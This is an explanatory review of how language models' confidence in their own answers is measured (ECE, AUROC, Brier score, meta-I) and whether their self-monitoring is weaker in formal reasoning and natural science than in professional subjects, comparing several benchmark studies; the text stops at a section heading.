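# Why language models judge their own answers better in some subjects than in others: formal reasoning and natural science as test cases

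## What is self-monitoring in a language model, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from a vast amount of human writing which piece is likely to come next. People now use these models to answer questions in law, medicine, physics and many other subjects, and the wrong answers usually read as fluently as the right ones. Self-monitoring is a model's judgment of whether its own answer is, or will be, correct. Researchers study it by attaching a confidence value to every answer and then checking the answers against a key. Self-monitoring requires only some signal from the model that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so the term doesn't imply awareness.

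Suppose a model answers hundreds of multiple-choice questions in law and physics and gives its confidence in each answer. Most of its wrong law answers come with low confidence, but it gives 95% to all its physics answers, right or wrong. A lawyer could use these scores to decide which answers to check, but they wouldn't help a physicist. One wrong physics answer at 95% wouldn't be enough to show this difference, because even when a model's confidence is perfectly accurate, one in twenty of the answers it gives 95% will be wrong.

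In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) found roughly this kind of gap across 33 models. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. The interpretation of this gap depends on where the confidence values came from and how the separation was measured.

### Where the confidence value comes from

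The easiest way to get a confidence value from a model is to ask how sure it is. Its answer, given as a number or a yes or no, is called stated confidence. This method works with any model, including commercial ones that give users only text, but models tend to reuse a handful of round numbers.

Token-probability confidence skips the asking. At every step a model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For a free answer of $L$ tokens, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities:

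$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores about −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. Dividing by $L$ keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The score still partly measures fluency, since a true answer in unusual words gets a low score. Even so, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that confidence from token probabilities tends to separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does.

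Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) combined the two in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "true", which they called P(True).

Another option is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness on, and count how often the answers agree. If eight samples out of ten give the same answer, the model's confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much computing as asking once, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

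Finally, researchers can use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the model will answer correctly, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). A probe needs access to these activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. It also has to predict success better than simpler signals do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that long solutions and those with low token probabilities are wrong more often, and that question difficulty is also a predictor.

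The benefit of using a model's internals varies a lot. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared predictors with and without them, using AUROC, which measures how well a predictor separates correct answers from incorrect ones (0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect). On multiple-choice questions, the internals added 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where the outputs alone already came close to the maximum score, the internals added less than 0.005.

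Confidence measures also differ in timing. Advance confidence is measured after the model reads the question but before it answers, and after-answer confidence is measured once it has answered. Advance confidence has a single value per question, so it can't distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one at the same question. After-answer confidence might be able to, because it can vary with the answer.

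### Discrimination and calibration

If a model reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) gives the similar example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day.

This model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. But its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability called discrimination.

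The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

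Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. The model that always gives 90% confidence puts all its answers in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.9, so its ECE is zero.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that gives every answer the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

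For example, suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidence 95, 90 and 70, and two wrong ones, with confidence 90 and 60. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer at 95 is higher than both wrong ones, which earns 2 points. The one at 90 ties with the wrong answer at 90 and is higher than the one at 60, which earns 1.5. The one at 70 is higher only than the wrong answer at 60, which earns 1. The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUROC is 0.75.

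AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all five leaves it at 0.75. ECE depends on their values and on how they are binned. These five answers have an ECE of 0.35 with ten equal-width bins and 0.21 with two. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so it would be a mistake to compare ECE values across the two papers.

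The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$, written as a probability, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the five answers above score 0.25. The score is popular because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, but that also makes it hard to interpret. The table shows all three measures for four invented models. The last row uses an example from Cacioli, with scores calculated here for a model that is right 80% of the time.

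| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 70% on 20 answers (14 right) | 90% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| 99% on every answer | 99% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 95% on every right answer, 60% on every wrong one | 80% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.074 |

The last model has the worst ECE of the four, but it is the only one whose confidence scores can be used to identify every error. The third has by far the best Brier score because it makes hardly any errors, even though its confidence scores are no help in identifying them.

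By a standard identity, the Brier score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The last term does not depend on confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) concludes that a better score cannot be credited to calibration alone. The problem is worse when comparing subjects, because a model can get a better Brier score in one subject just because that subject is easier.

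### Answering only above a threshold

Discrimination matters most when a system is allowed to keep quiet. A hospital or a law firm might let a model answer when its confidence reaches some threshold and pass everything else to a person. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe such a system with two quantities. For a threshold $\tau$:

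$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{answers with confidence}\ge\tau}{\text{all questions}},\qquad \text{selective accuracy}=\frac{\text{right answers with confidence}\ge\tau}{\text{answers with confidence}\ge\tau}$$

Of the five answers in the earlier example, a threshold of 90 keeps three, two of which are right, so selective accuracy is 67%. A model that ranked its answers perfectly would have kept the three right ones and scored 100% at the same coverage. Lowering the threshold to 70 raises selective accuracy to 75%, or three right out of four, because a right answer was ranked below a wrong one.

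Recalibrating would not help here. If it changes the confidences but not their order, and the threshold moves with them, the system answers the same questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about selective accuracy. The constant-90% model is the extreme case, because any threshold accepts either all of its answers or none.

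*Chinese Decision* (2026) provides a real example in its tests of three models of different sizes. The largest had a higher ECE but was still the best of the three for handing doubtful cases to someone else. When each model skipped the 20% of decisions it was least confident about, accuracy on the rest was 94.7% for the largest and 92.5% for the smallest. Part of that lead reflects the largest model's higher overall accuracy, but it also came out ahead on a measure that removes the effect of overall accuracy.

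Calibration is still useful for setting thresholds, because if answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, an operator can choose a threshold for a target error rate without much trial and error. It also matters when one threshold has to serve several subjects. If a model is overconfident in physics but not in law, its wrong physics answers will rank too high in a combined list, and correcting the two subjects separately changes the order of that list. AUROC is not a perfect guide to thresholds either. Rabanser and Papernot note that ranking systems by AUROC can give a different order from ranking them by the area under their accuracy–coverage curves.

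Mixing subjects can also make a model's self-monitoring look better than it is. If a model answers each of 100 law questions with 95% confidence and gets 95 right, then answers each of 100 physics questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its AUROC within each subject is 0.5. Pooling the 200 answers raises the AUROC to 0.75, purely because the model is less confident in the harder subject. Measuring how well a model monitors itself in physics therefore requires computing the AUROC from physics questions alone.

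### Where the measures come from

Most of this is older than language models. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, describes an observer who must decide whether a faint signal is present. Its basic data are the hit rate (how often the observer reports a signal that is there) and the false-alarm rate (how often the observer reports one that isn't). From these it derives $d'$, a measure of how well the observer tells the two situations apart, in units of the noise:

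$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve.

Research on metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, applied the same tools to confidence. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) quotes an early psychologist, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy were related on the whole but that confidence was "not a reliable index of accuracy." The "Type 2" version of these tools measures how well people detect whether their own answers are correct. A hit is high confidence in a right answer, and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every confidence threshold gives the Type 2 ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. For the five answers above, the curve passes through false-alarm and hit rates of (0, 1/3), (1/2, 2/3), (1/2,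 1) and (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.75, the same value that counting pairs gives.

In an early landmark study of language models, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Besides P(True), they introduced P(IK), for "I know", which is a model's estimate, before answering, of the probability that it will be right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the same trivia-trained predictor's AUROC was only 0.624. Adding training on other tasks, but not on GSM8K, raised it to 0.752.

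The trivia-trained predictor scored 0.928 on plain arithmetic, higher than on trivia, so these results aren't clear early evidence that mathematics is hard to self-monitor. Its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.194) than on trivia (0.151), which means it ordered the arithmetic questions well but got the level of confidence wrong. The models tested were much weaker than today's, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the two methods are still relevant.

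### Correcting for difficulty

AUROC changes with performance on the task itself, which is a problem when comparing subjects. Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-$d'$ to deal with this. Suppose someone judges whether a pattern tilts left or right and then rates their confidence. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce those confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-$d'$ to the person's actual $d'$ measures efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the person used all the evidence behind the decision when rating their confidence, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost.

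The calculation requires a choice between two alternatives, such as left or right, or signal present or absent. An open question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer that choice, and the model always produces some answer, so there are no hit and false-alarm rates from which to calculate $d'$. A researcher can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but Cacioli explains that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 for any model. Cacioli used this ratio in an earlier version of the paper but has since dropped it. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), still reports comparisons based on Cacioli's ratio, which are unreliable for this reason.

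Research on humans offers no ready substitute. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on two-choice tasks, since most of them apply only to such tasks. None of the measures had every desirable property, and many depended strongly on task performance.

The replacement that Cacioli adopts comes from Dayan and drops the two-choice requirement. It asks how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known. With $a$ as accuracy, the initial uncertainty, or entropy, is

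$$H(\text{correct})=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

and normalised metacognitive information, which Cacioli writes as meta-$I_{2r}$, is

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r}=\frac{H(\text{correct})-H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The second entropy in the numerator is the average uncertainty about correctness that remains once the confidence level is known. The measure is 0 when confidence provides no information about correctness and 1 when it fully determines whether the answer is correct.

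Dayan calculates the numerator of meta-$I_{2r}$ for a human volunteer who got 855 of 998 trials right, which gives an initial entropy of 0.593 bits. Of 420 high-confidence answers, 415 were right, leaving 0.093 bits of uncertainty. Of 578 low-confidence answers, 440 were right, leaving 0.793 bits. The weighted average of the two is 0.499 bits, so confidence removed 0.094 bits. Dividing this by the initial entropy gives a meta-$I_{2r}$ of about 0.16. The AUROC for the same data is about 0.73, so a meta-$I_{2r}$ that looks very small can accompany fairly good discrimination between right and wrong answers.

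The measure requires confidence to be grouped into bins, and small samples inflate it, so Cacioli randomly shuffles the confidence values 2,000 times to estimate the score produced by chance, then subtracts it. The measure also ignores direction, so a model with low confidence in its right answers and high confidence in its wrong ones would score well, whereas its AUROC would fall below 0.5. It doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty either. In Dayan's simulations, even an ideal rater with exactly the evidence used to make the decision scores lower as the task gets harder. A low score in a hard subject may therefore reflect the subject's difficulty as much as the model's self-monitoring.

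In practice, the choice between this measure and AUROC may matter less than the theory suggests. Cacioli computed both for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, and the two measures ranked the models identically, though four models is a small sample for comparing rankings. On the trivia set, the ranking also matched how much each model's accuracy rose when the less confident half of its answers were withheld. The gain was 26.3 points for the model with the most informative confidence and 17.4 points for the model with the least.

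Marking errors distorted the results far more than the choice of measure did. The automatic marker in Cacioli's earlier versions had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the model whose confidence had ranked as most informative dropped to third of the four.

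## Do other benchmarks rank the subjects the same way?

The subject ordering in Cacioli's 33-model atlas comes from a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Cacioli gave every model 250 questions in each of six domains, such as formal reasoning and natural science, and asked for its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average AUROC in applied professional subjects, which include law, was 0.098 higher than in the lowest domain, with a 95% interval of 0.073 to 0.129. If this gap comes from the subjects and not from MMLU's choice of questions, it should appear with other questions too.

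Most other comparisons of subjects report calibration or accuracy, so they can't directly test a claim about discrimination. The closest match is Cacioli's own signal-detection study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*

### Science comes last on trivia questions

In that study, Cacioli gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the models answered in their own words. Cacioli measured confidence from token probabilities. The table shows meta-$I_{2r}$, where a higher score means more informative confidence.

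| Domain | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral | Llama 3 Base | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

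Science and technology has the lowest score for all four models. Popular culture has the highest for three of them, and for Llama 3 Instruct it is only 0.005 behind sports.

Science ranks last by only a small margin for some models. Llama 3 Instruct scores 0.10 lower in science than in its next-lowest domain, but Gemma scores only 0.005 lower in science than in geography, and Llama 3 Base only 0.013 lower than in sports. The 95% intervals extend about 0.02 either side of each model's score over all 5,000 questions. They should be nearly three times as wide for the 634 science questions alone, so the small margins could easily be due to chance.

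The agreement between the models is better evidence than any single margin. If each model's weakest domain were random, all four would share it about once in 216 times. The four results aren't independent, though, because the models answered the same questions and two of them are versions of Llama 3.

Science may also score low partly because these small models found the science questions hard, since meta-$I_{2r}$ doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty.

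The study also covers only part of the atlas ordering. It has no categories for mathematics, logic, law or medicine, and its science questions are trivia, which mostly require recall rather than calculation. It therefore supports the low position of natural science but can't confirm that professional subjects come first or that formal reasoning is weak.

### The scoring error

The marking error in earlier versions of the study came from an automatic marker that accepted an answer only if it matched an entry on a list of correct answers or was spelled almost the same. Wordy answers often failed both tests, and Mistral was the wordiest model.

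Cacioli's corrected marker also accepts any answer that contains a listed answer word for word. Its agreement with human markers rose from 0.76 to 0.86, with 1.4% false positives. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and the other three models gained 2.7 to 5.0 points.

The correction undid one of the study's main findings, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. On the old marks, ranking the four models by accuracy on TriviaQA gave the exact reverse of ranking them by meta-$I_{2r}$, a rank correlation of −1.00. On the new marks the correlation is −0.80, and on a second question set, Natural Questions, it is zero.

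The result for science got stronger. Science had previously come last for only three of the four models, because Gemma's weakest domain was geography. The earlier version's claim that arts and literature was the strongest domain for every model did not hold up, because its table had left out popular culture and sports.

Human markers checked another 630 answers and found that 18.4% of the answers the new marker still rejected were right. This rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. It might also differ between subjects, for example if scientific answers can be written in more ways than singers' names. That would distort the comparison of subjects.

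### Mathematics in ConfidenceBench

A newer benchmark seems to put mathematics in a much better position. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
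- high-precision mathematics, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result
- recalling a particular word from a well-known book
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Each model stated a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right, and the researchers used these to calculate Brier scores over three runs. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. The clear exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was neither. It also had the worst overall Brier score, 0.367, compared with 0.103 for the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

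This is good news for anyone using these models for arithmetic, but it doesn't conflict with the atlas. A model that makes hardly any errors can get an excellent Brier score even if its confidence doesn't distinguish them from its correct answers. With so few errors, there is also very little data to test whether it does.

The benchmark has no law, medicine or natural science category either, so mathematics can't be ranked against them. The problems were in the three categories other than mathematics. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions, while strong models stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but guessed right more often than that.

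### Law and engineering on MMLU-Pro

A more direct challenge comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 7,870 of its questions in nine disciplines to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model reasoned step by step, then gave an answer letter and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers asked each question ten times, took the most common answer and the median confidence, and repeated the test with five wordings of the instructions.

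The table averages their results over the five wordings. The last column, calculated for this report, is the ECE of a hypothetical model with GPT-4o mini's accuracy that states 90% confidence in every answer.

| Discipline | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if confidence were always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 81% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Economics | 75% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Psychology | 74% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics | 73% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
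| Computer science | 68% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Physics | 63% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| History | 57% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Engineering | 41% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Law | 39% | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Law and engineering are by far the worst calibrated, although law belongs to the atlas's best domain. Mathematics is in the middle. If this were a ranking of self-monitoring, it would contradict the atlas.

But the ranking is almost the same as the ranking by accuracy, except that biology swaps places with economics and law with engineering. Zong and colleagues say the results for law and engineering fit earlier findings that calibration gets worse when a model moves to a new domain. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o mini got about 60% of those questions wrong and stayed confident.

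The imaginary model's ECE is within about 0.05 of the real value in every discipline, even though its AUROC is 0.5 in all of them. A table like this one can therefore arise even when a model discriminates equally well in every subject. GPT-4o mini may well have discriminated better in some disciplines than in others, but we can't tell from its ECE. Difficulty doesn't explain the atlas's ordering so simply, because the professional subjects had the best AUROC there but the lowest accuracy.

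### Overconfidence rises with difficulty

The same pattern appears across many more models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a probability. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The averages below cover five of the six sets and were calculated here from the results for individual models.

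| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 |

The models were heavily overconfident in logic, which fits the atlas's low score for formal reasoning. In science, they were slightly underconfident and had their lowest average ECE of the six sets, which doesn't seem to fit the atlas's results at all.

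The overconfidence in logic came mostly from models that couldn't solve the puzzles reliably. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each got at least 95% right. None of these four was overconfident by more than 5 points, and GPT-o3 was underconfident by 15. The other seven models got 37% right on average and reported 78% confidence.

The sample is also small. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the set from 230 puzzles to 86.

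The sixth set varies the difficulty within a single subject. The researchers told each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model guessed the age at death and gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The models were overconfident for the one-year range, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability, from official US life tables, was 9.6%. They were underconfident for the 20-year range, where their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

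Accuracy drops as questions get harder, but confidence drops by less. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it also occurs in people. Some models had probably memorised the life tables, but the effect remained when the researchers kept only answers with no sign of memorisation.

Confidence varies somewhat with difficulty. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers (2026)* reports that Llama 3.1 70B was more confident in the factual domains where it was more accurate. It also warns that when all questions are pooled, results from the easy domains mask poor calibration in the hard ones.

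Difficulty doesn't fully explain why calibration differs between subjects. The models in Michael and colleagues' study were about as accurate in reading comprehension as in science, but their underconfidence was more than twice as large in reading. Still, a difference in calibration between two subjects means little until someone compares questions of similar difficulty.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

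The subjects grouped under "natural science" might differ a good deal from one another. The MMLU-Pro results give separate figures for biology and physics but not for chemistry. GPT-4o mini's ECE was 0.13 in biology and 0.30 in physics, a difference of 0.17. The imaginary model that always states 90% has a difference of 0.18, so the difference in accuracy between the two subjects could by itself account for the gap.

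*LADDER (2026)* has results on MMLU questions from all three sciences. It rates each subject as strong, medium or weak for each of three models, apparently by accuracy rather than by the quality of the models' confidence. College biology was strong for all three models. College chemistry was medium for two and weak for one, and college physics was medium for one and weak for two. But conceptual physics was strong for two of the three models, so difficulty varies within physics. Each subject has only 25 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by 4 percentage points.

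The atlas also reports an AUROC for individual subjects, but a typical model made only about 20 errors in a whole domain. Dividing those errors among several subjects leaves too few to tell whether a given model monitors itself better in chemistry than in physics. Cacioli also found that models that did well on one subject were no more likely to do well on another subject in the same domain than on a subject in a different domain.

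Some well-known science benchmarks seem like obvious places to look for better data, but none of them settles the matter.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. No published work seems to compare confidence across its three subjects. Its most widely used version has only 198 questions, so a model that got 90% right would make about 20 errors across the three subjects combined.

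**Humanity's Last Exam** has 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of fields. *Humanity's Last Exam (2025)* reports accuracy for each subject, but calibration error only for the text-only questions as a whole. The eight models it tested on these questions in early 2025 got between 2.3% and 13.4% right, with calibration errors between 73 and 89 points. Current models are far more accurate, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

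The high calibration errors reflect high confidence combined with very low accuracy, and they don't measure discrimination. A low calibration error wouldn't have meant that the answers were reliable either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* gives the example of a model that has zero calibration error because it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

Errors in the exam's answer key also distort comparisons between subjects, because models will appear to judge their own answers less well in subjects where the key is less accurate. *HLE-Verified (2026)* describes a biology and medicine item whose key placed the cause of an eye-movement paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem. A model that confidently gave the right location would have counted as confidently wrong. The kinds of fault differed between subjects, and physics had relatively few overall.

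**ChemBench** has more than 2,700 chemistry questions. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, the paper that introduced it, found that the best models on average outperformed the best human chemists in the study but made overconfident predictions. Because ChemBench covers only chemistry, it can't show whether models judge their own answers worse in chemistry than in other subjects.

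**AA-Omniscience** comes closest to covering the same range as the atlas. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Models don't state a confidence. The instructions tell them to say so when they don't know, and the score penalises wrong answers:

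$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Here $c$, $p$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and $a$ is the number of questions the model declined to answer. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with 44, compared with 4.8 for the best model in 2025.

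These results can't be used to rank the subjects, because the scores are rescaled within each domain so that the best model gets the highest score and the worst gets the lowest. They show which model does best in law, but not whether models in general do better in law than in science. The index also combines how much a model knows with whether it holds back when it doesn't know. If a model answers every question and no answer is partly correct, its score depends only on its accuracy.

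Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partly correct answers. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate is not evidence that a model is good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

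### How much of the disagreement comes from the measure?

The cleanest test calculates both measures from the same answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation (2026)* does this for some small models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The figures below use stated confidence. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, ARC contains school science questions, and the MMLU row mixes subjects.

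| Questions | Gemma accuracy | Gemma ECE | Gemma AUROC | Llama accuracy | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 19% | 0.549 | 0.658 | 47% | 0.218 | 0.565 |
| MMLU (mixed) | 58% | 0.194 | 0.608 | 56% | 0.106 | 0.601 |
| ARC (science) | 74% | 0.082 | 0.534 | 73% | 0.095 | 0.568 |

For Gemma, the two measures give opposite rankings. Mathematics has the worst calibration but the best discrimination, and the reverse is true for science. If Gemma was overconfident at every level of confidence in mathematics, its average confidence there was about 73%, close to its accuracy in science. It was far too confident about the maths problems overall, but it still tended to give higher confidence to the ones it got right.

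Mathematics is again Llama's worst-calibrated subject. It also has the lowest AUROC of the three, but only 0.003 below science, which is effectively a tie.

So the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of subjects and could explain most of the apparent conflicts with the atlas. The poor results for law on MMLU-Pro, the good results for mathematics in ConfidenceBench and the good results for SciQ all come from measures that depend heavily on accuracy. The same reasoning applies to results that seem to agree with the atlas, so overconfidence on logic puzzles is not evidence of poor discrimination in formal reasoning.

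Gemma's high AUROC in mathematics, by contrast, is a disagreement about discrimination itself. It comes from one very small model that got only 19% of the problems right, so it is weak evidence against an average over 33 models. But it does show that mathematics need not come last for every model and set of problems.

The choice of questions can matter even more than the subject. The same paper includes TruthfulQA, a question set designed to elicit common misconceptions. With stated confidence, the AUROC was 0.417 for Gemma and 0.301 for Llama, so both models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. With a version of P(True) instead, Llama's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose to 0.818. On that measure, mathematics was lowest at 0.594, followed by science at 0.624 and MMLU at 0.652, an order closer to the atlas's. These swings are several times larger than the 0.098 gap between the atlas's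 best and worst domains.

The table compares each study with the atlas, in which professional subjects come first and formal reasoning and natural science come last.

| Study | Models | Confidence signal | What it measures | Result by subject | Agreement with the atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli, TriviaQA | 4 | Token probabilities | Discrimination | Science and technology lowest for all four | Agrees on science; no mathematics or professional subjects |
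| *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* | 2 of those tested | Stated | Both | Mathematics has worse calibration than science for both models, but the best discrimination for Gemma | Mixed on discrimination |
| Zong and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 1 | Stated | Calibration | Law and engineering worst | Appears to disagree on law; accuracy could explain it |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 15 | Stated | Brier score | Mathematics good for nearly all models | Appears to disagree on mathematics; high accuracy could explain it |
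| Michael and colleagues | 11 | Stated | Calibration | Overconfident in logic, slightly underconfident in science | Appears to agree on logic and disagree on science; accuracy could explain both |
| Jackson and colleagues | 36 | Declining to answer | Knowledge and restraint combined | Different models lead in different domains | Cannot tell, because scores are rescaled within each domain |

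## Is self-monitoring one ability across subjects and models?

A model can get a good AUROC in two ways. Its confidence might reflect its own strengths and weaknesses, for example that it is weak at geometry and strong at algebra. Or its confidence might reflect which questions language models in general get wrong, and would then predict another model's results about as well as its own. The scores in Cacioli's atlas can't separate the two, because AUROC compares each model's confidence only with whether that model's own answers were correct.

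If models mostly rely on a shared sense of difficulty, a low AUROC in natural science might mean that hard science questions don't look hard, in which case the score would reflect the questions as much as the models.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this by comparing the confidence of 20 models on the same questions. The models ranged from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were six benchmarks:

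- **SQuAD**: 1,000 factual questions that normally come with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, which the researchers removed
- **MMLU-Pro**: 1,000 exam questions, with the answer options removed
- **LegalBench**: 1,000 questions about whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause
- **MATH**: 500 competition problems
- **Omni-MATH**: 1,000 olympiad problems
- **SciCode**: 421 scientific programming tasks

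Before attempting a question, each model wrote a brief explanation and then predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without extra help. In a second version, the researchers told the model that it had answered correctly with the help and asked whether it could have done so without it. The results below come from the first version unless stated otherwise.

Moran and Whiting were looking for individuated metacognition, which they define as a model's capacity to assess its own abilities question by question, in a way specific to that model and without using those abilities. The last condition matters a lot in mathematics.

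### How much do the models agree about difficulty?

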